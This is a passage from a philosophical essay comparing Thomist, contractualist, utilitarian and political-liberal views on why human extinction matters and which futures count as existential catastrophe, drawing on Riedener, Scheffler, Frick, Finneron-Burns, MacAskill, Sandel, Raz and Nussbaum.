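A believer could accept any one of these arguments without the others. Riedener also thinks she could accept them without sharing Aquinas's views on contraception, the death penalty or animals. That seems right, and it means many more Christians might agree with him. He doesn't claim to speak for all Christians, and notes that Paul seems to have thought celibacy best for everyone and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil.

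### "God will not let it happen"

Riedener argues that faith is no reason to neglect the risk of extinction, though many believers would say they can leave humanity's survival to God. A Christian may trust that whatever happens on the road has its place in God's plan, but she still stops at red lights and checks her brakes. She might think extinction is a special case, because God promised after the Flood never to destroy all life that way again. Riedener replies that other passages, especially in Revelation, describe the world ending after a great war, and that a God who has permitted all the misery we know about might permit extinction too.

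The comparison with road accidents falls short because human extinction, unlike road deaths, might contradict the creeds. In *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, a Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University addresses this problem. He notes that Aquinas regarded a universe without humans as an impossible supposition, which creates a difficulty for a Thomist who wants to prevent human extinction. He answers that nobody had the power to end humanity when the Church formed its doctrines. He follows theologians who argue that God has not fixed the date of the end and that it depends partly on what people do, and he warns Christians not to rely on Christ's return to save them from man-made disasters.

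A former Catholic replied to him that Christ is supposed to return to judge the living and the dead, so somebody must still be living. On that reading, humans cannot go extinct before the Second Coming, and a believer has no reason to guard against it. She would still have reason to guard against a war that killed nearly everyone, and in practice she would take most of the same precautions, though not to prevent extinction.

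### "We would not intend it"

Aquinas introduced the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits people to cause a harm they foresee but could never rightly intend. A person who kills an attacker in self-defense may intend only to save her own life. A laboratory director might similarly say that he intends to cure diseases and that the end of humanity would be an unwanted side effect.

Riedener answers that Aquinas excused unintended harm only under certain conditions. The harm must be proportionate to the good and necessary for achieving it. Aquinas also held people guilty of homicide if they killed by accident without taking due care. A driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time doesn't intend to hit anyone, but he isn't taking due care. Riedener thinks humanity is behaving like that driver, because it could take many precautions without losing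 much of what it wants from new technology.

He concludes that the duty to reduce the risk is a duty not to do something, like the duty not to kill, rather than a duty of charity, where Aquinas let people favour those close to them. It therefore makes no difference that the victims may be centuries away, and nobody can make up for neglecting the duty by giving generously to the poor. The Thomist is also limited in what she may do to fulfil it. She may not kill an innocent scientist to lower the risk, whereas a utilitarian might have to if that lowered it enough.

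This is the least convincing step in the argument. The citizen who gives her savings to a hospital is not endangering humanity, so it is hard to see how she has broken a duty not to endanger it. Riedener can say that she shares in the failure because he treats humanity as one collective agent, an assumption he admits may be controversial. A Thomist who rejects this assumption could say that the duty falls on laboratories and governments, and choose her own charities as before.

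### What the Thomist case leaves out

Riedener limits his argument to extinction that humans cause and that leaves no non-human intelligence to succeed them. The argument therefore doesn't cover the asteroid telescope, which the committee agreed on so easily. He thinks Christians should defend humanity against natural disasters too, but allows that letting one happen might be less grave than causing extinction ourselves.

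Riedener also leaves open what to think if humanity turned itself into artificial intelligence. Humans might have failed in their purpose, because the species had ended, or fulfilled it by perfecting their ingenuity. The Thomist on the committee was sure that happy software would be the end of humanity, but she could not cite him for that, and another Thomist might disagree.

Riedener suggests that people can reach similar conclusions without Christianity. His arguments from natural law and humility are essentially a form of perfectionism, the view that there is a standard of human excellence we ought to live up to. His third argument needs only the belief that humanity has a special value. An atheist can hold both views, though they may count for less to her. If no God has reserved decisions about life and death for himself, causing extinction by accident is still terribly reckless, but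 calling it prideful adds little. Total utilitarians hold neither view, so they have to rely on adding up welfare.

### Why it matters that others survive us

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. If a pandemic killed everyone, the difference would be that nobody would be left after them. Secular philosophers disagree about why that matters.

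Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that humanity's survival matters because so much of what we do now depends on it. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many of them would lose interest in curing cancer, reforming institutions or having children.

Part of their distress would be for friends and relatives killed by the asteroid. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to a P. D. James novel in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still expect a full life, but he finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread, and that people might even stop enjoying music and food. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means only that other people go on living after we die.

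Scheffler points out that everyone alive today will be dead fairly soon, yet world leaders do not treat this as a crisis. He concludes that if we would despair at the non-existence of people we will never meet, then in one respect their existence matters more to us than our own survival. He takes this as evidence of how much we depend on later generations, not of how unselfish we are.

The conjecture is about psychology, and Scheffler says he is speculating. He separates the claim that people would stop valuing their work from the claim that it would really be worth less. He accepts the second claim for cancer research but is less sure about a historian's study of the Bulgarian army. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever. So the strength of this reason varies with what a person is doing.

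He thinks non-human persons might be some consolation if humans died out, but doubts that we would find their survival as good as our own. A utilitarian would see no loss if these successors were just as happy as we would have been.

Scheffler mainly addresses people who, like him, do not expect to survive their own deaths, whereas the Thomist does expect to. Like them, she might see less point in cancer research if humanity were about to end, but she would still hope for eternal life, and Scheffler worries that such a belief could reconcile people "too readily" to the end of life on earth. The two can vote together, even though his argument may do little to persuade her and hers does nothing to persuade him.

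In a later book, Scheffler lists four kinds of reason to care about future generations: our interest in living valuable lives, our love of humanity, our wish to preserve other things we value, and a kind of reciprocity between generations. Greaves, who reviewed the book, suspects that he has mostly described how people feel. If someone asks why she should worry about future generations, telling her that people love humanity does not help much, because she can ask why she should love it. *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (Scheffler 2021) presents such reasons as motives that can work alongside moral ones. Extra motives are useful to a committee that wants votes, even if they would not prove anything to a sceptic.

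### Humanity as something worth keeping

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake, and that we respond properly to this value by trying to sustain humanity into the future. Mogensen groups this with the view that we should conserve existing valuable things. For example, someone who loves an ancient forest wants it to survive but need not want as many forests as possible.

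Frick contrasts his view with the idea that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, explain that he defends the "intuition of neutrality", on which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. One of his arguments, taken from the philosopher John Broome, concerns road safety. A crash barrier that saves a young woman's life may also bring hundreds of her descendants into existence. Their combined well-being would far exceed hers, but officials ignore it when they decide what the barrier is worth.

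Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that officials may leave the descendants of the people saved out of road safety assessments because they have no idea how those descendants' lives will go. When people assess genetic research meant to spare future children from disease, they do count the children. If that is the better explanation, road safety policy gives Frick little support. This explanation doesn't refute him either, since someone can value humanity for its own sake whatever she thinks about adding people.

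Frick's view seems to fit the quiet Earth, where humanity carries on without growing. It is harder to apply to the happy software, because we would first have to know what humanity is. Finneron-Burns, who defends a rival view, notes in *‘Humanity’* that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival would consist in. She finds that people often talk about humanity as something like a corporation, separate from its individual members.

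### Wronging people who exist

Finneron-Burns starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. People may reject a rule only because of what it would do to some individual, so they cannot object on behalf of the universe or add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one.

On this view, extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early, causing them pain or making them live in dread. Finneron-Burns denies that it also wrongs the people who would otherwise have been born, because someone who never exists bears no burden and has no interests to ignore.

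Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates "equivalence views" from "further-loss views". On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On a further-loss view, it is also bad that humanity is gone. Finneron-Burns's view is close to the first, and Frick's is a clear case of the second. Both would do a great deal to stop a pandemic, but they disagree about the childless generation. Frick would say that something precious had been lost, while a contractualist may not mind, since nobody has a complaint.

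She would object if the choice were not unanimous, because anyone who wanted humanity to continue could complain of the loss of purpose that Scheffler describes. But if everyone is content, his conjecture gives her no reason to object.

Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists could go further. They draw on Derek Parfit's last paper, which argued that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. On this view, preventing a happy life leaves nobody worse off but withholds something that would have been good for someone. Beard and Kaczmarek compare this with creating a child whose life will be worse than nothing. They suspect Finneron-Burns would agree that this wrongs the child. If people can have a complaint about a terrible life we chose to give them, it is not obvious why they can have no claim to a good one.

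A fairly natural contractualist answer is that the suffering child exists and we have to justify ourselves to her, whereas if we create no one, there is no one to whom we owe a justification. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the claim comes from the person as she would be in the other outcome, where she is alive and glad to be. They accept that a contractualist need not be persuaded by this, and they regard refusing to count possible people as one of several legitimate positions.

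Finneron-Burns also worries that claims to be created would make nearly every act wrong, since almost anything we do keeps somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that a claim to be created differs in kind from a claim to be made better off, and can have lower priority. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it also means that a painless extinction might be only mildly wrong. Because contractualists consider complaints one person at a time, $10^{17}$ weak claims would not add up to an overwhelming one.

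### Ord's five reasons, and how far the views agree

Ord gives several such reasons in the second chapter of *The Precipice*. The first two are that a catastrophe could kill everyone alive today, and that it would destroy everything later generations might have been and done. He also appeals to the past, borrowing Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. If we let humanity end, we end a line of some 10,000 generations and abandon everything they handed down. Ord adds that a civilisation that gambles with its survival lacks virtues such as prudence and patience, much as a reckless person does. His last reason is humanity's cosmic significance. If there is no other intelligent life, our extinction would leave nobody able to understand or admire the universe.

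A reader needs to accept only one of these reasons to care about extinction, so the list suits a broad coalition. Some of the reasons also resemble Riedener's. Recklessness is close to pride, and an atheist who believes that humans are alone in the universe may value them almost as highly as Aquinas did. The reasons still differ in which events they apply to and how much they count.

| View | Reason | Events covered | Weight |
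|---|---|---|---|
| Thomist (Riedener) | Natural law, humility and the value of God's image | Extinction that humans cause and that leaves no successors; natural extinction with less certainty | A strict duty, which charity elsewhere cannot offset |
| Scheffler | Present activities depend on later generations | Any early end of humanity, including a painless one | In one respect, more than our own survival |
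| Frick | Humanity is valuable for its own sake | The end of humanity, however it happens | Does not come from the number of happy lives |
| Finneron-Burns | Harm to people who exist | Extinction that kills or distresses people, but perhaps not a painless, voluntary end | As much as the harm to each person |
| Beard and Kaczmarek | Possible people may have claims too | Extinction that prevents good lives | Possibly less than the claims of existing people |
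| Ord's appeal to the past | We hold humanity in trust | Extinction that we could have prevented | Extra weight, but no fixed amount |
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of well-being | Anything that prevents vast numbers of happy lives, but not replacement by happy software | In proportion to the well-being lost |

### Sharing a reason or only a conclusion

A well-known precedent for this kind of agreement dates from the late 1940s. While the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions what such rights could be based on. Jacques Maritain, a French Thomist philosopher, reported that when someone expressed surprise that champions of violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights, they answered that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

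Philosophers of public reason dispute whether that is enough when a state makes laws that bind everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three positions. Jürgen Habermas seems to require a strong consensus, in which all citizens accept a law for the same reason. Jonathan Quong, who follows Rawls here, requires only a weak consensus. One citizen may support a law because it promotes equal opportunity and another because it protects religious freedom, provided everyone recognises both as valid considerations. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend convergence, the view that a law is justified if each citizen has a sufficient reason to accept it, even if that reason carries no weight for anyone else.

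Suppose a parliament imposes strict safety rules on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The Thomist supports the rules because carelessness would be a form of pride, and the utilitarian supports them because of the $10^{17}$ lives. These separate reasons would satisfy Gaus and Vallier. Quong would want a reason that both citizens can recognise, and they have an obvious one, which is that an escaped pathogen might kill them. For threats like this, the choice between these two views of public justification makes little difference.

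Whether citizens must share the reasons that justify a law matters much more if births fall so low that humanity will peacefully die out within a few centuries, and the government proposes a tax to encourage people to have children. The Thomist can appeal to natural law, but Quong would not count that as a public reason. Gaus and Vallier, who defend convergence, would count it, but they also require that every citizen have a sufficient reason of her own, including the contractualist who sees nothing wrong with humanity dying out peacefully. If she has no such reason, the tax is not justified to her. Convergence therefore allows more kinds of argument but does not necessarily justify more laws.

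Quong objects that citizens who agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it may be unable to regard one another as justified in supporting it. For example, the utilitarian, who rejects natural law, can say that the Thomist has good reason to support the safety rules only if he believes that good reasons can vary from person to person, which is itself a disputed philosophical view. Gaus and Vallier reply that a law must be justified to each person it binds, and that free people will not all reason in the same way.

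Their reply seems fair for a single decision such as buying a telescope, because nobody needs to consult the committee members' reasons after the vote. But people have to keep applying a concept. If a statute required an agency to prevent "existential catastrophe", someone might ask a court whether gradual replacement by software qualified. Judges often settle such questions by looking at a law's purpose, and here the Thomist and the utilitarian would have voted for the law with opposite purposes. Other critics of convergence also raise the problem of interpretation, and they add that citizens with no shared reasons have less assurance that others will keep to the agreement.

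Rawls wanted more than convergence, since the parties to an overlapping consensus also share a political conception. Riedener's paper is a good model of how a Thomist might find support for such a conception in her own doctrine. But Riedener starts from Bostrom's definition of existential risk and narrows it to the cases that suit his arguments. Finneron-Burns would narrow it differently, so the two have not yet agreed on a conception for their doctrines to support.

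### One concept or several

Greaves offers the best argument that a single concept underlies these different reasons. She thinks Scheffler's reasons may all stem from the fact that future generations matter. On this view, we love humanity and want our work to outlast us because we recognise this fact, which is also where utilitarians start. If she is right, people who give different reasons for preventing extinction are describing the same loss in different ways.

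That may be true of Scheffler, but it is hard to extend to the others, whose reasons differ in substance and not only in wording. Finneron-Burns denies that anyone loses anything by never being born, and Frick values humanity without wanting more happy people. Riedener's Thomist objects partly because extinction would show us to be proud creatures who overreached. She could hold this objection even if she thought future happiness worthless.

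It is more accurate to say that they hold several concepts with a common core. If $E_i$ is the set of events that doctrine $i$ gives its adherents reason to prevent as catastrophes, then the list they can all accept is

$$\bigcap_i E_i$$

and each new doctrine either leaves the list as it was or shortens it. For the views in the table, it contains the early and violent death of everyone, through human fault, with no successors. It probably contains a large asteroid too, though Riedener is less emphatic about that. It does not contain the childless generation, and antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, would challenge even some of what remains. All these arguments also come from Christians or from secular philosophers in the Western tradition, so a Buddhist or a Confucian might shorten the list again.

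Within that core, the agreement is more than a modus vivendi, because each side acts on its own moral convictions, as Rawls required. Neither a Thomist majority nor a utilitarian one would have reason to become careless about engineered plagues once it no longer needed the other side's votes. But the agreement may not last as long as humanity does. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that our strongest reasons for prolonging the species come from particular attachments and projects, like those Scheffler describes, and that impartial reasons will probably favour hastening its end one day. Followers of the rival moral views, who had always agreed about extinction, might then disagree about it in the last generations.

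## The case against seeking a neutral concept

A critic could say that the committee should start by asking which futures really would be ruinous, even if some people dispute the answer, instead of keeping only the catastrophes every doctrine accepts. On this view, a concept of existential catastrophe should rest on the best account of the good.

Another kind of critic distrusts the word "humanity". Anyone who announces a threat to all of us also claims to speak for all of us, and the speaker is often a powerful state or a well-funded institute. Both kinds of critic reject neutrality, but the first wants more conviction about the good, and the second would worry about anyone with enough conviction and power to act on it for the whole species.

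### Setting aside a grave question

Rawls asks citizens to set aside their moral and religious convictions, though not to doubt them, when they settle the basic terms of political life. The political philosopher Michael Sandel (1994) objected in his review of *Political Liberalism* that if a conviction might be true, it might also matter more than the social cooperation we gain by setting it aside. Whether it is reasonable to set aside a grave moral question therefore depends partly on its answer.

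Sandel's first example is abortion. If the Catholic Church is right about when human life begins, a state that leaves the decision to each woman permits some 1.5 million killings a year. A liberal would then have to show that toleration and women's equality justify those deaths, much as one might defend civilian deaths in a just war. Sandel thinks a fetus early in its development differs from a child in a morally relevant way, but he wants defenders of abortion rights to argue for that difference openly. In *Abortion and Public Reason*, Rose quotes Sandel's later reply to the philosopher Thomas Nagel that relying on the Catholic position being false "is not to 'bracket' the underlying moral issue, but to answer it".

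Sandel's other example is the 1858 debate between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted each territory to decide for itself about slavery, because he thought Americans would never agree on its morality and a national policy might start a civil war. Lincoln answered that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to how the vote went. A political liberal can condemn slavery today by appealing to equal citizenship, which the Civil War and the civil rights movement made part of American political culture. Sandel points out that the political culture gave much less support for that appeal in 1858, when the Supreme Court had recently ruled that African Americans were not citizens.

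Suppose a government adopts the cautious definition of ruin that both committee members could accept, in which humans die out early and leave no sentient successors. The government takes no position on replacing people with happy software and lets each country decide. If the Thomist is right, the government has treated the end of humanity as a local matter, as Douglas treated slavery. If the government instead forbids the replacement forever to keep the peace, and the utilitarian is right, it has given up perhaps $10^{52}$ lives. The utilitarian could fairly ask why agreement is worth that many lives. No country has a settled tradition about digital minds that the committee could appeal to.

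Unlike Douglas, the political liberal can reply that the decision should wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists deferral among citizens' options when public reason does not settle a question, along with mutual accommodation and random procedures. Deferral was no answer to slavery, because people remained enslaved in the meantime. But as long as nobody has begun to replace humanity, the utilitarian loses very little from a temporary hold. Sandel's objection becomes strong again once waiting harms someone. If conscious software already existed and its owners mistreated it, a government that declined to say whether it mattered would be in much the same position as Douglas.

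Sandel also doubts that disagreement about the good is special, since citizens argue just as persistently about justice, for example over taxes, immigration and capital punishment. If reasonable disagreement disqualifies Thomism as a basis for law, it is unclear why it doesn't also disqualify principles of justice. Jonathan Quong answers that people who disagree about justice still have some normative common ground, whereas religious disagreements go deeper. His answer seems right for the committee's dispute over how much to spend on telescopes, since both members accept that the money could save lives elsewhere. It doesn't help with the quiet Earth case, where they disagree about what would count as a loss.

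### Reasonable or true

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended liberalism without neutrality. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, describes the perfectionism behind this position, which holds that the state has a duty to promote the good of its subjects. For Raz, the central good is autonomy, or self-direction. Nussbaum (2011), in *Perfectionist Liberalism*, explains that Raz combines this with moral pluralism, the view that many incompatible ways of living are good. People need a wide range of options to be autonomous, and pluralism explains why that range is worth having.

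A concept of ruin built on an account of the good need not pick out one ideal future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that some goods, such as friendship and understanding, may not be comparable. A follower of Raz might say that humanity is ruined if people permanently lack a decent range of worthwhile options. Her list of catastrophes would be much like Porter and Gibbons's, but she would defend it by saying that autonomy makes lives better.

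Raz objected that Rawls presents his principles as reasonable but not as true. Rawls requires people to put these principles ahead of religious duties they believe to be true, and Raz asked why they should. An official might similarly tell a scientist to abandon her research because it could lead to human extinction. If she asked whether extinction would really be so terrible, the official might reply that the government takes no view, but that reasonable people can accept its definition of ruin. The scientist may well think this a poor reason to give up her career.

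Defenders of public reason compare Rawls's restraint to the rules of a courtroom, where a judge excludes hearsay even though the trial is meant to establish whether the defendant is guilty. Quong adds that a theory of public reason need not explain why people should give its conclusions priority, because individuals can decide that for themselves. This works well for the committee, since the Thomist can cite natural law and the utilitarian can cite the number of lives, and neither needs the government to tell them that extinction matters.

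The official could also go further than Rawls would and claim that everything on the short list truly is a catastrophe, without saying whether the list is complete. Some philosophers think public reason can use an ordinary, "political" idea of truth without a philosophical theory of truth. If they are right, Raz's question is a problem mainly for someone who presents the short list as the whole truth about ruin.

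Raz had another objection that is harder to answer. If principles must be acceptable to people as they actually are, a few stubborn objectors can block almost anything. If they need only be acceptable to people who reason well and have decent values, that acceptance seems to add nothing to the claim that the principles are correct. Raz suspected that no stable position lies between the two. Defenders reply that a moderate standard may be workable, or that public justification was never supposed to imitate consent.

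For extinction, the difficulty is someone who would welcome it. If the committee counts her as reasonable, it must take extinction itself off the shared list. If it excludes her because she does not value human life, it has used a view about what is valuable to decide who may object.

### How much survival secures

In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a more practical reason for looking beyond what everyone accepts. He distinguishes Surviving from Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of the future's value this century, whether through extinction or something like permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach.

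Write $S$ for the first quantity and $F$ for the second, and count the value of a failed future as roughly zero. The expected value of the future is then $S \times F$. MacAskill's illustration sets $S$ at 80% and $F$ at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. If we removed every threat to survival, we would be 20 percentage points more likely to get a future worth 10% of the best, a gain of 2%. If we instead made sure that any surviving future was the best feasible one, the gain would be 72%. The second gain is 36 times larger, and the general ratio is

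$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

With $S$ at 99% and $F$ at 1%, the ratio is 9,801. MacAskill still thinks that work on survival and work on improving the distant future are of roughly similar priority, because it is less clear that anyone can make the distant future better.

If he is right, a committee that considers only the losses everyone recognises may spend its effort on the smaller part of the problem. A future could fall far short and still be wonderful by today's standards, so few people would notice that anything had gone wrong. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think this is likely because they see a truly good future as a narrow target that our descendants will probably miss.

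But the ratio depends heavily on $F$, and $F$ depends on the theory of value that the committee was trying to avoid. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online debate, MacAskill discussed a future in which a very large population lives very well, at peace on a restored Earth, but is confined to the solar system and lasts only about five billion years. Roughly $10^{22}$ stars are within our reach, so if value grows in proportion to the size of a civilisation, this future has less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the value that was possible. MacAskill said that his common-sense intuitions reject that conclusion, though he finds the alternatives troubling too. Someone who thinks such a future is already 90% as good as the best would put $F$ at 0.9. With $S$ still at 80%, the ratio falls to about 0.44, and securing survival becomes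 more than twice as valuable as perfecting the future.

MacAskill's argument counts against making any concept of catastrophe our only guide, even an openly utilitarian one, so neutrality is not its main target. Greaves's formula, which explicitly measures value, compares the future after some event with the future we now expect. If we already expect a mediocre future, then getting one involves no loss, and the formula does not class it as a catastrophe.

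He also doesn't tell governments which future to aim at. He writes that we should act as if we had "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He would aim for "viatopia", his term for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. In viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could coexist, many futures would remain open and society would make collective decisions carefully. Ord's Long Reflection is one version. A political liberal could accept most of this as a description of good institutions, but not the assumption that outcomes have a single ranking for society to discover.

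In the symposium, a participant suggested that more people will support preventing extinction than improving the far future, so preventing extinction is easier but work on the far future is more neglected. MacAskill agreed, and thought the neglect mattered more. A cause's popularity can therefore be a reason for a donor to give elsewhere. A government is in a different position, because it spends money taken from people who disagree. It could be right for a donor to follow a theory that hardly anyone shares and for a government to keep to dangers that nearly everyone recognises.

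### Whether the state may take a side

Political liberals usually understand neutrality as a limit on how the state may justify its power. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* discusses Gerald Gaus's version, which requires officials to treat reasonable citizens' differing evaluative standards alike when justifying coercion. Gaus's principle does not settle which standards are correct. A neutral law can also have very unequal effects, since a ban on a technology will always disappoint whoever wanted it most.

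In The New York Review of Books, Nagel describes an impatient response to this restraint. Some progressives think liberals should just argue that conservative religious views on sex and abortion are false. Most liberals already believe this, so their claim not to rely on it looks phoney to these progressives. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about hidden values is somewhat similar, and a researcher who openly calls herself a transhumanist at least gives readers a position to argue with.

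That kind of honesty is a virtue in a researcher, but a government has a different role from a participant in the debate. Martha Nussbaum, who shares Rawls's approach, argues that the state should not rank its citizens' reasonable doctrines. In *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte II)* (2017), the Spanish translation of the second part of her essay, she considers life under Raz's ideal. Many religious citizens could not accept autonomy as he understands it without giving up part of their faith. Their government would tell them every day that their view of life was wrong, and Raz said in discussion that it might also try to convert them. Nussbaum calls this "expressive subordination" because the state publicly ranks some citizens below others, even if it tolerates them.

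Nussbaum compares a government that endorses a contested moral view to one that establishes a church. In a 1984 case, the American judge Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when a government endorses a religion, it tells everyone else that they are outsiders. A government could send the same message through its definition of ruin. If a national agency listed "humanity stays on Earth with modest technology" as an existential catastrophe, an Amish citizen would learn that her government ranked the kind of life she hopes will last alongside the death of everyone. That would insult her, and the utilitarian can avoid the insult by arguing his case in books and lectures instead. Nussbaum insists that citizens remain free to convert one another, and objects only when the government tries to convert them.

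Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, observes that the idea of respect for persons does much to distinguish political liberalism from its perfectionist rival. Perfectionists have their own account of respect. On that account, if the committee hears the Thomist out, answers her arguments and then outvotes her, it has treated her as someone whose reasons matter. Nor can a majority be neutral about everything. This is a fair point about ordinary policy, where she can try again next year, but it is less reassuring when the decision is permanent.

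Nussbaum thinks the best case for perfectionism comes from the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who held that most traditional religions and cultures are sexist to the core, and that the state should therefore argue for women's equality everywhere, not only in citizenship. Nussbaum disagrees, but concedes that without deep cultural change political liberalism will probably get its results more slowly. That delay is bad in itself, but if humanity were drifting into a future from which it could never return, a state that would not call that future bad might never get those results at all. Both sides have reason to fear lock-in, however, because a state that had misjudged the good could also make its own mistake permanent.

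### Who speaks for humanity

A definition of ruin could be free of utilitarianism and still serve the powerful. Hobson and Corry (2023) make this argument in *Existential security*, responding to Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who proposed a security policy for human survival. Sears used "existential security" to mean protecting humanity against threats to its existence, whereas Ord uses it to mean a lasting state of low risk.

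Sears drew on securitisation theory, which studies what happens when someone successfully presents an issue as a matter of security. The speaker names something valuable, says its survival is threatened, and so makes exceptional measures seem legitimate. In national politics, the valuable thing is usually the state. Sears proposed replacing the state with humanity and thought the logic would stay the same. Hobson and Corry doubt this, because the modern idea of security developed alongside national governments around the time of the Second World War and retains their practices, such as emergency powers and a division between "us" and "them".

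They worry in particular that the claim to protect a single humanity can hide how unequally people cause extreme risks and suffer from them. Governments and empires have also used "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude people, including those they called savages. They also object to the move from threats to risks. A threat is direct and looming, but a risk concerns the conditions under which harm might one day arise. A government that wants security against risks has to watch those conditions, and it can always find more of them to watch. Bostrom's proposal for global surveillance is their example of where this may lead. They fear that "a hegemonic set of interests" could end up "posing as humanity", with a global security elite enforcing the result through existing hierarchies.

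Changing the wording of a definition can answer the charge that it is utilitarian, but Hobson and Corry's complaint is about who gets to apply the definition, and to whom. Suppose every government accepted the extinction-only definition, and nobody thought it favoured any theory of the good. A few rich states could still use it to demand inspections of biological laboratories in poorer countries while exempting their own. They could use the moral-powers definition in the same way. A purely utilitarian definition, by contrast, does little harm if it is only discussed in a seminar.

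Tyler John, a researcher and philanthropic adviser who took part in the symposium, raised a related objection to improving the long-term future. He offered the "cynical and oversimplified" view that attempts to change humanity's trajectory are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. If he is right, this objection applies more strongly to anyone who rejects neutrality in order to pursue the best future than to the political liberal.

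The political liberal can answer that Rawls's criterion of reciprocity forbids what Hobson and Corry fear. Inspectors who demand entry to a laboratory in Nairobi owe its staff and government reasons that those people could accept as equals, and "humanity is in danger" will not justify exempting a laboratory in Boston. But nobody enforces the criterion between states, and the world as a whole has no shared democratic culture from which to draw such reasons.

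Hobson and Corry go further and suggest that any universal category will be partial, because the people who use it belong to particular communities. If that were enough to reject universal categories, it would also count against the hope in their final paragraph for "the valuing and nurturing of all lives". Their argument seems more useful as a warning about institutions. Giving up the language of humanity would leave each state to pursue its own security, and the weakest would probably do worst. But a concept of existential catastrophe does not by itself entitle anyone to act on it, and even a neutral definition leaves Hobson and Corry's question open if it doesn't specify who has that authority.

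### Fuller concepts beside a thin one

Most of these objections count against a thin public concept only if it is meant to be the whole truth or to set everyone's priorities. A government could use the short list to decide which dangers justify taxes and restrictions. The utilitarian could still believe that the quiet Earth would be a tragedy, and the Thomist that happy software would be the end of us, and both could write, preach and raise money for their views. The list would have to stay open to revision, so that the government did not imply that anything left out was harmless.

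Believers already accept something like this in the criminal law, which punishes theft and ignores most sins. A Catholic does not conclude that the state approves of envy. But a private project to shape the long-term future might decide how everyone else must live forever, which one person's sins rarely do. Suppose the utilitarian fails to convince the committee, founds a company and prepares to launch probes that will copy happy software across the galaxy. He is spending his own money and has coerced nobody. If the launch can't be undone, the Thomist will reasonably want him to justify it to her first, and the committee will have to discuss a future that it had agreed to leave off the list.

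## Which futures short of extinction count as ruin

The committee needs to decide in advance which futures it would call ruin, because the utilitarian might start something irreversible on his own. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody can identify a dystopia without first defining what is morally valuable. The committee can test that claim by applying each definition, and each member's doctrine, to the same few futures.

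In the first future, a cruel dictatorship rules the world permanently, and most people live in fear and poverty. The second is the quiet Earth, which we now suppose is just and sustainable as well as peaceful. In the third, everyone is comfortable and content, but schooling and supervision are so thorough that nobody can question the rules or choose another way of life. In the fourth, other intelligent beings replace humans. In the fifth, life goes on much as it does now, except that a religion its believers consider necessary to human life has disappeared for good. We will use Christianity as the example.

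| Future | Extinction-only definition | Value-based definition | Moral-powers definition | Total utilitarianism | Thomism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel, permanent world dictatorship | No | Yes, on most measures of value | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Just, sustainable society that never leaves Earth | No | Depends on $V$ | No | Yes | No |
| Comfortable but permanently unfree society | No | Depends on $V$ | Yes | No, if it has as many happy people | Disputed |
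| Replacement of humans by other intelligent beings | Depends on what "human" means | Depends on $V$ | Unclear | No, if they are happy and numerous | Disputed |
| Permanent disappearance of Christianity | No | Depends on $V$ | No, if people freely gave it up | No | Yes, if it could happen |

The extinction-only definition avoids disputes about value by excluding almost everything. The value-based definition gives no answer until someone supplies $V$, the measure of how good a history is. If the utilitarian or the Thomist supplied it, the definition's column would match that person's own. The definition gives a fairly firm answer about the dictatorship only because most measures of value give the same result for that case.

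### The disputed cases

Whether a Thomist would count dictatorship as ruin is less obvious than it looks. In *De Regno* (translated 1949), a book of advice for the king of Cyprus, Aquinas called tyranny the worst form of government. He argued that a tyrant rules for his own benefit and harms his subjects' souls as well as their bodies. Because a tyrant fears good people, he discourages virtue and breaks up friendships, and people who grow up in fear, he wrote, become "mean of spirit".

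But Aquinas also recalled that many Romans became Christians while the emperors were persecuting the faith. He believed that people's final good is the enjoyment of God after death, which a tyrant cannot simply abolish. He also thought a tyrant's government "cannot last long", because subjects hate it, fear is a weak support, and God brings tyrants down.

Technology could undermine part of that last argument. Aquinas observed that tyrants must spend more on their guards than they can steal from their subjects, but a ruler with automated police would not have to pay guards or worry about their loyalty. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI keeps in power permanently. A Thomist who thought this possible would probably call it a catastrophe, since it would hinder virtue in every later generation, though she might still think it less bad than the end of the species.

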